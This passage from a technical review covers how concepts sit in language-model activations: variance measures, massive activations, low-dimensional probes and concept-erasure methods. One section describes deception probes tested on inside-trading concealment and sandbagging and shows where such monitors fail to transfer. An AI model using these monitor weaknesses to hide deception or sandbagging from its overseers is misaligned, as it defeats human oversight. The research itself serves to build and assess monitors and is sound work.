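with Δ and the within-class covariance Σ as before. Take the earlier example of class means 4 apart with noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions. The ratio is 16/16,384, or about 0.001, yet the best probe has an AUROC of 0.998. Noise anywhere in the activation lowers the ratio, including noise that a probe can ignore. A layer with a lower ratio may therefore support a better probe.

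### Several measures of dimension

Researchers also measure how variance is spread over all directions, and usually report the result as an effective number of dimensions. Different ways of calculating this number can give very different answers for the same activations. Suppose activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 100 + 99 = 199, so the first coordinate holds just over half.

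| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Principal components needed for 50% of the variance | 1 |
| Principal components needed for 95% of the variance | 91 |
| Effective rank | 88 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 |

The effective rank starts from the standard deviation σ along each principal component. Dividing each σ by the sum of them all gives proportions p₁, p₂, and so on, and then

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

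If all directions vary equally, the effective rank equals the full number of dimensions. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It gives large components far more weight than the effective rank does, so it is about 4 where the effective rank is 88.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 10 million activations from a general text corpus. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families. Much of the difference comes from the last matrix in the attention block, which strongly shrinks some directions as it writes the heads' results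 into the residual stream.

A residual stream with an effective rank of 90% can still have much of its variance in a few directions, as the example with 100 coordinates shows. The effective rank would therefore be compatible with the shares that Poulis and colleagues found even if the two studies had used the same data. Wang, Ge and colleagues also excluded activations of extreme length, because a few of these can inflate the variance along certain directions.

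They tested how many directions the model uses by keeping only the leading components of the activations and measuring the effect on next-word prediction. They compared this with the damage from setting the activations to zero. For attention outputs, keeping 39.1% of the dimensions prevented 99% of that damage, but the residual stream needed 96.9% of its dimensions for the same result. So later layers use nearly all directions of the residual stream.

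Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in the residual stream at selected words in ordinary sentences. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models, the number fell gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, where very few components were enough to explain even 95% of the variance, and rose again in the last layers.

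Linear probes for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, stayed accurate in the collapsed layers, so the collapse did not remove grammatical information. Even if a handful of components hold 95% of the variance there, the remaining 5% can still contain a lot of information.

### Massive activations

The collapse coincides with a few very large values, known as massive activations. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Subramani found values as large as 8,000, compared with about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Early MLP layers write massive activations into a few coordinates at a few token positions, and those positions then attract attention from the rest of the text.

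In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how massive activations affect variance in the middle layers of nine models. The first column below gives the first principal component's share of the variance over 200,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The second, calculated from a separate sample, gives the next 64 components' share of the remaining variance.

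| Model | First component, share of all variance | Next 64 components, share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 66% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 34% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 48% |

The variance outside the first component is spread much more widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next 64 components hold 31% of it, whereas 64 random directions would hold 1.6%. The remaining 4,031 directions hold the other 69%.

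A few tokens can give one component 97% of the variance because variance grows with the square of the distance from the mean. If a fraction p of tokens is shifted by a distance M along one direction, the shift adds p(1 − p)M² to the variance. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very long activations. For these tokens alone to produce the 97%, M would have to be about 47 times the typical length of the rest of the activation. The component mostly separates those few tokens from the others and may be almost constant across ordinary text.

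The choice of tokens can therefore change the result greatly. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position of each text, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because massive activations also occur at later positions in that model. Li and Subramani saw no sharp collapse in Llama because they sampled words within sentences, which excluded the special token that opens a text, where Llama's massive activations are concentrated.

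The truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B would also account for a much smaller share of the variance if that first position were included. For example, if a direction accounts for 17% of the variance among ordinary tokens and is orthogonal to a dominant component that accounts for 96.7% of the total, its share of the total is less than 0.6%, even though a probe on final tokens works exactly as well as before.

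The share of variance that a few directions keep also depends on the layer and on how activations are scaled. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final block. Rescaling each token's activation to a common length removes much of the distortion, because tokens with unusually long activations no longer dominate.

A projection chosen to retain variance can thus score very well and still lose most of the content. Delisle and Tan demonstrated a version of this with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B captured 99.96% of the variance, but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. If a reconstruction captures the first component almost perfectly, its error on the rest is

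error outside the first component ≈ total error / (1 − first component's share).

For Qwen, that is 0.00037/0.00112, or about 0.33. The headline error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 890.

Large coordinates can also spoil the probe itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four emotional or mental states, such as happy versus sad, in eight chat models. They used only 20 to 24 questions per probe, each answered once under a prompt for each pole. In Gemma 3, which has a large share of its variance in a single coordinate, a plain difference of means gave probes whose separation between the poles collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

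Sampling noise can cause this. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000, the difference between two averages of 20 examples has a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(2/20), or about 316, even if the concept has no effect on that coordinate. This chance difference can be much larger than real differences of 5 or 10 in other coordinates. Martorell and Bianchi divided each coordinate's difference by its variance within the poles. This is the formula for the best probe, Σ⁻¹Δ, with correlations between coordinates ignored. On 40 held-out texts, the layers they selected gave separations between 1.54 and 6.29.

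### High shares of a different total

Some of the highest variance shares are for averages or sets of learned vectors instead of single activations. For example, a researcher might average the activations for each of 150 characters that a model can play, and report that a few components hold most of the variance among the 150 averages. Those same components can still hold very little of the variance among the activations that a monitor encounters.

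Averaging produces this effect by reducing noise. Suppose differences between characters account for 1% of the variance of single activations, and unrelated variation accounts for the other 99%. If each average covers 1,000 independent activations, the unrelated variance shrinks from 99 units to 0.099, while the differences between characters stay at 1 unit and so make up 1/1.099, or 91%, of the variance. For a monitor that scores one activation at a time, they still make up only 1%.

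The number of vectors also limits the number of dimensions. Once their mean is subtracted, 150 vectors span at most 149 dimensions, so 149 principal components always hold 100% of their variance. In a residual stream of width 4,096, 149 random directions would hold on average 3.6% of the activations' variance.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly averaging removes noise. They used language models to write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. For each pair, they computed a vector by taking the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of stories. With 8 stories on each side, two independently computed vectors for the same pair had a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity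 was 0.91 to 0.93.

These numbers fit a simple model in which each vector is the true difference plus noise, and the noise's squared length is inversely proportional to the number of stories. The expected similarity is then roughly the true difference's share of the squared length. A similarity of 0.43 at 8 stories means that noise makes up 57% of the squared length. At 128 stories, the noise's squared length is 16 times smaller, so the model predicts a similarity of 0.92, in line with the measurement. For 500 stories it predicts 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994.

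Even the noisy vectors from 8 stories separated new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. So a vector that is mostly noise can still be a useful detector, as long as the activations vary little along the direction of that noise.

The total is different again for variance among steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model's output towards a concept. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a theory of steering that summarises many interfering concepts by the first principal component of their directions. This component depends on where the directions point, not on how often the model uses them, so a very rare concept can influence it as much as one that is active in every sentence.

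Poulis and colleagues measured only the variance related to truth. They compared a general truth direction with one that reverses its meaning when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction explained about 10% of this variance and the reversing direction about 38%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. These percentages can't be compared with the 17% for simple city facts, because that figure is a share of all the variance in that set.

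### The dispute over where concepts lie

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, argue that models place concepts mainly in low-variance directions. But the truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B hold 20 to 1,200 times the variance of a random direction, which suggests the opposite. Most of this conflict arises because the two groups measured different things.

Acharya and colleagues studied 27 concepts in 17 models, including verb tense, male versus female, and country versus capital. For each concept, they gave the model pairs of single words and averaged the differences between the two words' final-layer activations. They compared the resulting vector with the principal directions of the model's unembedding matrix. This matrix has one vector for each token, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final residual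 stream.

For each concept vector, Acharya and colleagues went through the directions from highest to lowest variance until they had covered half of the vector's squared length. By then they had passed 92.6% of the matrix's variance on average, compared with 75.8% for random vectors, so the concept vectors lay further towards the low-variance end. Subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels whatever the two words share, which could have produced this result artificially. They therefore repeated the analysis in some of the models with directions from sparse autoencoders and from linear probes, and reached the same conclusion.

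This analysis measures variance among vocabulary vectors, which may differ from variance among activations. In 18 models, Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the unembedding vector of the token a model is about to predict with the main directions of variance among activations, and found them nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence that the two spaces differ, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is also nearly at right angles to any particular axis. But if their main directions do differ, concept vectors could lie in low-variance directions of the unembedding matrix and still have high variance in the activations. Acharya and colleagues also note that the covariance of activations may have a different structure.

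Their result also varies between models. In Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, concept vectors reached half their squared length at 73.8% and 77.1% of the variance, almost the same as random vectors, at 74.8% and 77.1%. In OLMoE-1B-7B, concept vectors reached it earlier than random vectors, at 62.0% against 73.6%, which puts them towards the high-variance end. Acharya and colleagues still count all 17 models as showing the effect, because every model is negative on a second score. But random vectors in the Qwen models are also negative on that score, at −0.16 to −0.21, so Llama-3.2-1B's score of −0.14 is not evidence that its concepts avoid high-variance directions. The effect is clearest in the Qwen models and SmolLM2. The Llama 3.2 results do not conflict with the measurements of truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

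Even with the same covariance matrix, "most of the vector lies in the tail" and "the direction varies more than a random one" can both be true. The variance share of a direction is a weighted sum:

variance share = E₁s₁ + E₂s₂ + … + E_d s_d,

where E is the fraction of the direction's squared length along each principal component and s is that component's own share of the variance. Suppose the first of 4,096 components holds 90% of the variance. A direction that has 1% of its squared length along this component, and the other 99% among the quietest components, holds at least 0.9% of the variance. This is 37 times the average for a random direction, although nearly all of the vector lies in the tail.

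The choice of data also matters. Scherbakov and colleagues report similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 at 8 stories for their 1,036 concepts. If the noise in the two sets of stories is independent, this implies that the gap between a concept and its opposite accounts for roughly 4–5% of the variance among the stories' averaged activations. The share would be lower if the matched plots made some of the noise cancel, but it would fall to the level of a random direction only if almost all the noise cancelled. On these stories, activations vary far more along concept directions than along random ones, as they do along truth directions in the datasets of Poulis and colleagues.

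But half of these stories express the concept and half express its opposite, and a rarer concept adds less variance. If only one passage in a thousand involved the concept, the same gap would contribute about 0.02% of the variance, slightly less than the average for a random direction.

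## Probes restricted to a few dimensions

In two studies from 2026, 64 to 100 principal components of the activations held enough information to detect a concept well. But in one of them, the choice of which of those components to use strongly affected whether a deception probe worked on new kinds of deception.

### Keeping 64 principal components

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions, such as "Who would ever agree with this?", from genuine requests for information. They used about 5,000 labelled questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Projecting the activations onto the first 64 principal components changed the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe by less than 0.01 at every layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, 64 components are under 1% of the 8,192 dimensions.

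Yao and colleagues explain this by variance. The 64th component accounts for well under 1% of the variance and each later one for even less, so they conclude that the discarded directions together account for only a minor share. That does not follow, because 3,000 directions with 0.01% each would account for 30%. Another possible explanation is that a difference-of-means probe weights each direction by the gap between the class means, so a direction with a small gap barely affects the probe's score, even if it separates the classes well.

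For example, take two uncorrelated directions. The first has a gap of 2 and a within-class standard deviation of 1, and the second has a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each has a d′ of 2 on its own, but the second holds only 1% of the variance.

| Probe | AUROC with both directions | AUROC with the first only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.923 | 0.921 |
| Best linear probe | 0.977 | 0.921 |

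Dropping the second direction barely reduces the difference-of-means probe's performance, because that probe gives the direction little weight, but it reduces the best linear probe's performance much more. The result for difference-of-means probes may therefore not hold for logistic regression, and Yao and colleagues report the full-width comparison only for difference-of-means probes. Within the 64 components, their logistic regression probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85–0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8–0.85 on the Reddit ones. The Reddit training set had only 384 examples, so the projection may have helped there by reducing overfitting.

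### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

A projection can keep all the information a monitor needs and still produce a probe that fails on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested separately for lost information and for failure on new data. They trained deception probes on layer 15 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the activations over all tokens of each response. Their training data came from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They removed ambiguous cases, which left 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses.

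The probes were tested on three other datasets. In the first, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In the second, the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. The third covers sandbagging, which here means deliberately underperforming on some tasks as instructed.

A probe trained on the full role-play activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reporting, 0.874 on confirming and 0.606 on sandbagging. To test whether the necessary information was present, Yoo and Skapars rescaled every coordinate to the same variance and kept the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They then trained new probes on only these components, using labelled examples from each target dataset, and obtained AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The 100 components therefore held enough information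 to detect all three kinds of deception, but the direction learned from role-play did not transfer well.

Cutting the activations to 100 components also removes less than their full number of dimensions suggests. The 231 training examples span at most 230 dimensions once their mean is subtracted, and logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights puts no weight outside that span. The "full" probe therefore used at most 230 dimensions.

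Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder targets.

| Training labels | Components used | Reporting | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play | 19, chosen from written descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play | 14–15 on average, chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
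| Target dataset | 100 | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the third row, they started with no components and added one at a time. At each step they fitted a probe to the role-play labels with each remaining component added in turn, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the target. They stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001, then scored the finished probe on target examples held out from the search. The finished probes used an average of 15 components for reporting, 8 for confirming and 14 for sandbagging. This procedure needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so the scores show what a good choice of components could achieve, not what an operator could expect without such labels.

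Using the same number of highest-variance components worked as well as the search on confirming, the easy target, but did much worse on the other two. The search often chose components with little variance. For confirming, a search on the whole dataset chose seven components, all ranked 28th or lower by variance.

Choosing components by their weight in a probe didn't reproduce the result either. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activation. The components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target did well on reporting, but they did worse than the search on confirming and gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging.

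The components that best separate the target classes can make a probe worse than guessing. This can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. For example, suppose two uncorrelated components each have a within-class variance of 1, and deception shifts them by 1 and 2 in role-play but by 1 and −1 in the target.

| Probe | AUROC on role-play | AUROC on target |
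|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, both components | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Trained on role-play, first component only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trained on target, both components | – | 0.84 |

The second component helps a probe that learns its sign from target data but hurts one that learns it from role-play. Removing the component from the role-play probe lowers AUROC on the training dataset but doubles it on the target, so an operator who looked only at held-out role-play examples would choose the wrong probe.

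These results don't establish that there is one subspace for deception in general. The search selected no component for all three targets, and only five for two of them. Random selections of the same sizes from 100 components would produce between three and four such repeats on average.

### Choosing components from descriptions

An operator who wants to detect a new kind of deception may have no labelled examples of it. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose components without target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that reflected surface cues or task-specific wording.

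No component received more than 6. Because the ratings were noisy, Yoo and Skapars ran the procedure twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times. One of them, component 62, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Component 9 scored only 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project status. But the search with target labels had selected it for both reporting and sandbagging, so either the description was incomplete or the component helped for reasons unrelated to deception.

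A probe trained on role-play with the 19 components beat the full-activation probe on all three targets. On reporting, it closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the search with target labels:

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78.

On sandbagging it closed 25%. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both of these targets, and the 81 components that GPT-5-mini's ratings had excluded did worse on all three. The improvement therefore probably didn't come simply from using fewer dimensions.

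Even the improved scores are low for a monitor. Under the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.881 corresponds to catching about 26% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.662 to catching about 4%. The evidence also comes from only one layer of one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the selected components while the model was running, so it is unknown whether the model uses them as the descriptions suggest.

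### How many directions a concept needs

The number of directions a concept needs depends on the layer, the training data and how the probe uses those directions. Truth is the best-studied example. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, spanned by a general truth direction and a direction that reverses when a statement is negated.

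A simple model shows why the second direction matters. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is

t·g + t·p·r,

where g is the general direction, r is the reversing direction, and the two are at right angles. (Here g and r can have any length.) Among affirmative sentences, truth moves the activation along g + r, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points that way. When the same probe scores a negated sentence, the truth-related part of its output is

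t(|g|² − |r|²).

The probe ranks true negated statements above false ones if g is longer than r, and below them if r is longer. If r and g are equally long, it can't separate the true negated statements from the false ones.

This matches what Poulis and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, where the reversing direction was still strong, a probe trained on affirmative city facts had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting property of how it represents truth.

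A truth monitor may need only one number, the projection onto g, even at a layer with both directions. In the simple model, if the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, r cancels out of the difference of means and leaves g. The second direction, r, is needed to explain why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails.

Rhetorical questions may need more than one direction, because the label covers several kinds of question. The directions that Yao and colleagues learned from Twitter and from Reddit had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2–0.4, yet each reached an AUROC of roughly 0.7–0.8 on the other dataset. When they ranked the same questions with both directions, the two top fifths often shared less than a third of their questions, whereas two random fifths would share about a fifth. On Reddit, the Reddit direction favoured questions that organise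 a long argument, while the Twitter direction favoured short, pointed ones and ranked a genuine request for information second. A monitor with an acceptable AUROC may therefore detect only some forms of a concept well.

For some concepts, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, one direction can't be enough. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, and found the circle of weekdays in both models. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day α lies near

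(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Keeping only the first coordinate gives Monday a score of 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday both 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both −0.90. That is enough to detect Monday with a threshold, but not to tell Tuesday from Sunday. With both coordinates, a linear probe can detect any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend. It can't detect "Monday or Thursday", because no straight line separates those two points from the other five. A monitor for that concept needs both coordinates and a nonlinear probe.

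Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the circle to another day, and replaced everything else in that activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Two dimensions therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that these models used for this task. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model may not be able to use a readable feature for a given task. It is unclear how common such features are, because Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret.

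A single direction can also hold two unrelated concepts. One small text classifier detects eight properties of a sentence, including whether it mentions food and whether it mentions a country. In a hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes detected seven of the properties almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.49 for countries. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.99. The classifier had stored the food and country properties along nearly the same direction. The projection's sign shows whether the sentence mentions food, and its size is near zero when the sentence mentions a country. Squaring the projection onto the food direction gave an AUROC of 0.98 for countries. Reducing the activation to this projection therefore loses almost nothing about either concept, but a linear probe on the projection detects only food.

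### Accurate results from meaningless directions

A monitor could also score activations along several named directions, for example one each for evasiveness, confidence and deception, and feed the scores into a final classifier. If that classifier performs well, this is weak evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this for image models in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the systems they studied, a model's activations are converted into scores for concepts such as "striped", and a classifier is trained to identify the image from those scores alone.

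Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones. As the number of random directions grew, the accuracy of the final classifier approached that of a classifier trained on the full activations. Systems with named concepts did only marginally better than systems with the same number of random directions.

The reason is that a trained classifier can undo the mixing. Suppose activations vary in only two dimensions, a for colour and b for shape, and two random directions give the scores s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b. Neither score measures colour, but

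(s₁ + 2s₂)/7 = a.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, projections onto m random directions are almost certain to determine them exactly. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which 64 random directions lost most of the separation in a 4,096-dimensional space. The noise there was equally strong in all 4,096 directions, whereas here the activations occupy far fewer dimensions.

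Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the named concept scores were correct, using artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose concepts are known. They learned the concept directions from visually different images and compared two ways of turning the scores into a final answer. A trained classifier was right 100% of the time, but a fixed rule that would be perfect if the concept scores were correct was right only 21% of the time. When an object detector supplied the concept labels for training, the classifier again reached 100%, but the fixed rule got 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing among 36 classes.

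An operator could apply both checks to a language-model monitor by comparing its named directions with the same number of random ones and testing each named score against labels for that concept alone.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to guard against a different problem, probes that memorise words. A control task gives each word type a random label. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, most of its accuracy could come from memorisation. A probe that scores 92% and 60% on the same two tasks gives better evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

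Restricting a probe to a few dimensions reduces the risk that it memorises its labels. A linear probe with an intercept can memorise random labels for about 4,097 words when trained on 4,096 coordinates, compared with 65 words when trained on 64 components. But a probe on few dimensions can still pick up a systematic confound such as sentence length. A control task would not reveal this, because its random labels are unrelated to length.

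### When a nonlinear probe helps

Nonlinear probes need more data than linear ones, which is a drawback to using them by default in monitors, even if the days of the week and the food direction might suggest doing so. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared linear probes with two nonlinear kinds, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries and a small neural network. The probes had to detect which of two groups a sentence mentioned, such as men or women. Hai and Li trained and tested each probe on 300 sentences, of which 100%, 30% or 10% mentioned a group. Any other sentences were neutral and had random labels. They tested four such contrasts in six models, mostly versions of GPT-2, at each of the three percentages, for a total of 72 settings.

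| Probe | Median AUROC relative to linear | Settings where it beat linear by more than 0.005 | Settings with detection above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| Support vector machine | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |
| Small neural network | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |

The medians mean that the linear probe was ahead of each nonlinear probe in at least half of the settings. But the design left nonlinear probes little room to win. When every sentence mentioned a group, linear probes already had an AUROC of about 1.0. When only 30% did, the random labels set a ceiling for any probe. In a random positive-negative pair, both sentences are neutral with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and the probe can only guess. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC is at most

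0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

The linear probes scored 0.67–0.73 in these settings. The comparison therefore shows that flexible probes overfit at this sample size, but it provides little evidence about concepts that a model stores nonlinearly. One such concept is the country feature in the small classifier, where switching to a nonlinear probe raised the AUROC by 0.5.

The largest gain Hai and Li found was 0.035. Three of the four gains came from BERT, the model whose linear probes fell furthest below the ceiling. Hai and Li recommend nonlinear probes mainly as a diagnostic. If a nonlinear probe clearly beats the linear one on held-out data, the linear monitor is missing information that the activations contain. If it does not, a sample of a few hundred examples may be too small to train it.

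## What removal and intervention reveal outside the probe's direction

When researchers delete a probe's direction from a network's activations, a new probe can often still find the concept in what remains, and sometimes the network behaves just as before. Deletion is the reverse of restricting a probe to a few dimensions, because it discards the retained subspace and keeps the complement. For a direction q of length one, it replaces each activation x with

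x − (q·x)q.

After removing a probe's direction, researchers check whether any probe can still read the concept and whether the network's output has changed. The two checks can give conflicting results because a network may carry information it does not use.

### Deleting one classifier after another

A single deletion often fails to hide a concept from new linear probes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the deletion:

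1. Train a linear classifier for the concept.
2. Delete the direction of its weights from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

They tried this on GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, using the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier told the two gendered groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, about the same as guessing, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

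The earlier noise-cancelling example, where the class means differ only in the first coordinate, shows why one round of removal may not be enough. Deleting the best probe's direction, (1, −0.9), leaves the perpendicular direction, (0.9, 1)/√1.81. Along this direction, the class means still differ by 1.34, with a standard deviation of 1.38, so a new probe has an AUROC of 0.75. Deleting the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0), instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the classes are identical.

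*Null It Out* estimated that dozens to hundreds of directions hold gender, but much of that number probably came from its method of repeated deletion. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the difference-of-means direction with a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The number of directions a method has to delete is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

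### Whether the model uses what was deleted

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT, an early transformer, uses to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection to delete a property from the final layer's activations, then passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word.

Any large deletion can damage a model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each deletion. Accuracy was about 94% without any deletion.

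| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions deleted | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
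| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Deleting coarse part of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while random deletion lowered it by only 4 or 5. Probes could also read phrase boundaries well, yet deleting that information did not lower the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in model accuracy after deletion, although six properties are too few to establish much.

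The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations removes nearly everything, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct label for the deleted property and retrained the word-prediction layer. This restored accuracy to at least 92% for the other properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had removed other information too.

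Whether BERT appears to use phrase boundaries also depends on the input. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, accuracy was 57.7% without deletion, 56.2% after deleting information about where phrases end, and 57.3% after random deletion. They also deleted information only from the last layer, so earlier layers could already have used phrase boundaries.

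### Equal means leave nothing for a linear probe

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for hiding a concept from linear probes, which is that all classes have the same mean activation. No linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant output, for any convex loss, including those of logistic regression and least squares.

A linear probe scores an activation x as b + w·x. If every class has the same mean activation μ, the probe's average score is b + w·μ in every class. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score, so a probe that ignores the input and always outputs b + w·μ does at least as well. Conversely, if the class means differ, some linear probe beats every constant under the loss of logistic regression.

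The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes, with Δ as the difference between their means, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − Δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·Δ), where w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

It thus measures the concept with the best probe's weights (the filter, in Haufe and colleagues' terms) and subtracts along the difference of means (the pattern).

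In the noise-cancelling example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second, up to a constant. With balanced classes, the mean squared change to the activation is 1.19, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to its average. The first coordinate keeps the part that is predictable from the second, which contains no information about the class.

LEACE needs to delete at most 17 dimensions to remove a concept with 18 classes. When the researchers repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still did not fully hide the concept. The damage to word prediction from LEACE was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas the damage from iterative nullspace projection peaked at layer 6. Much of the damage that iterative nullspace projection caused in the earlier layers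 was therefore probably a side effect of deleting so many dimensions.

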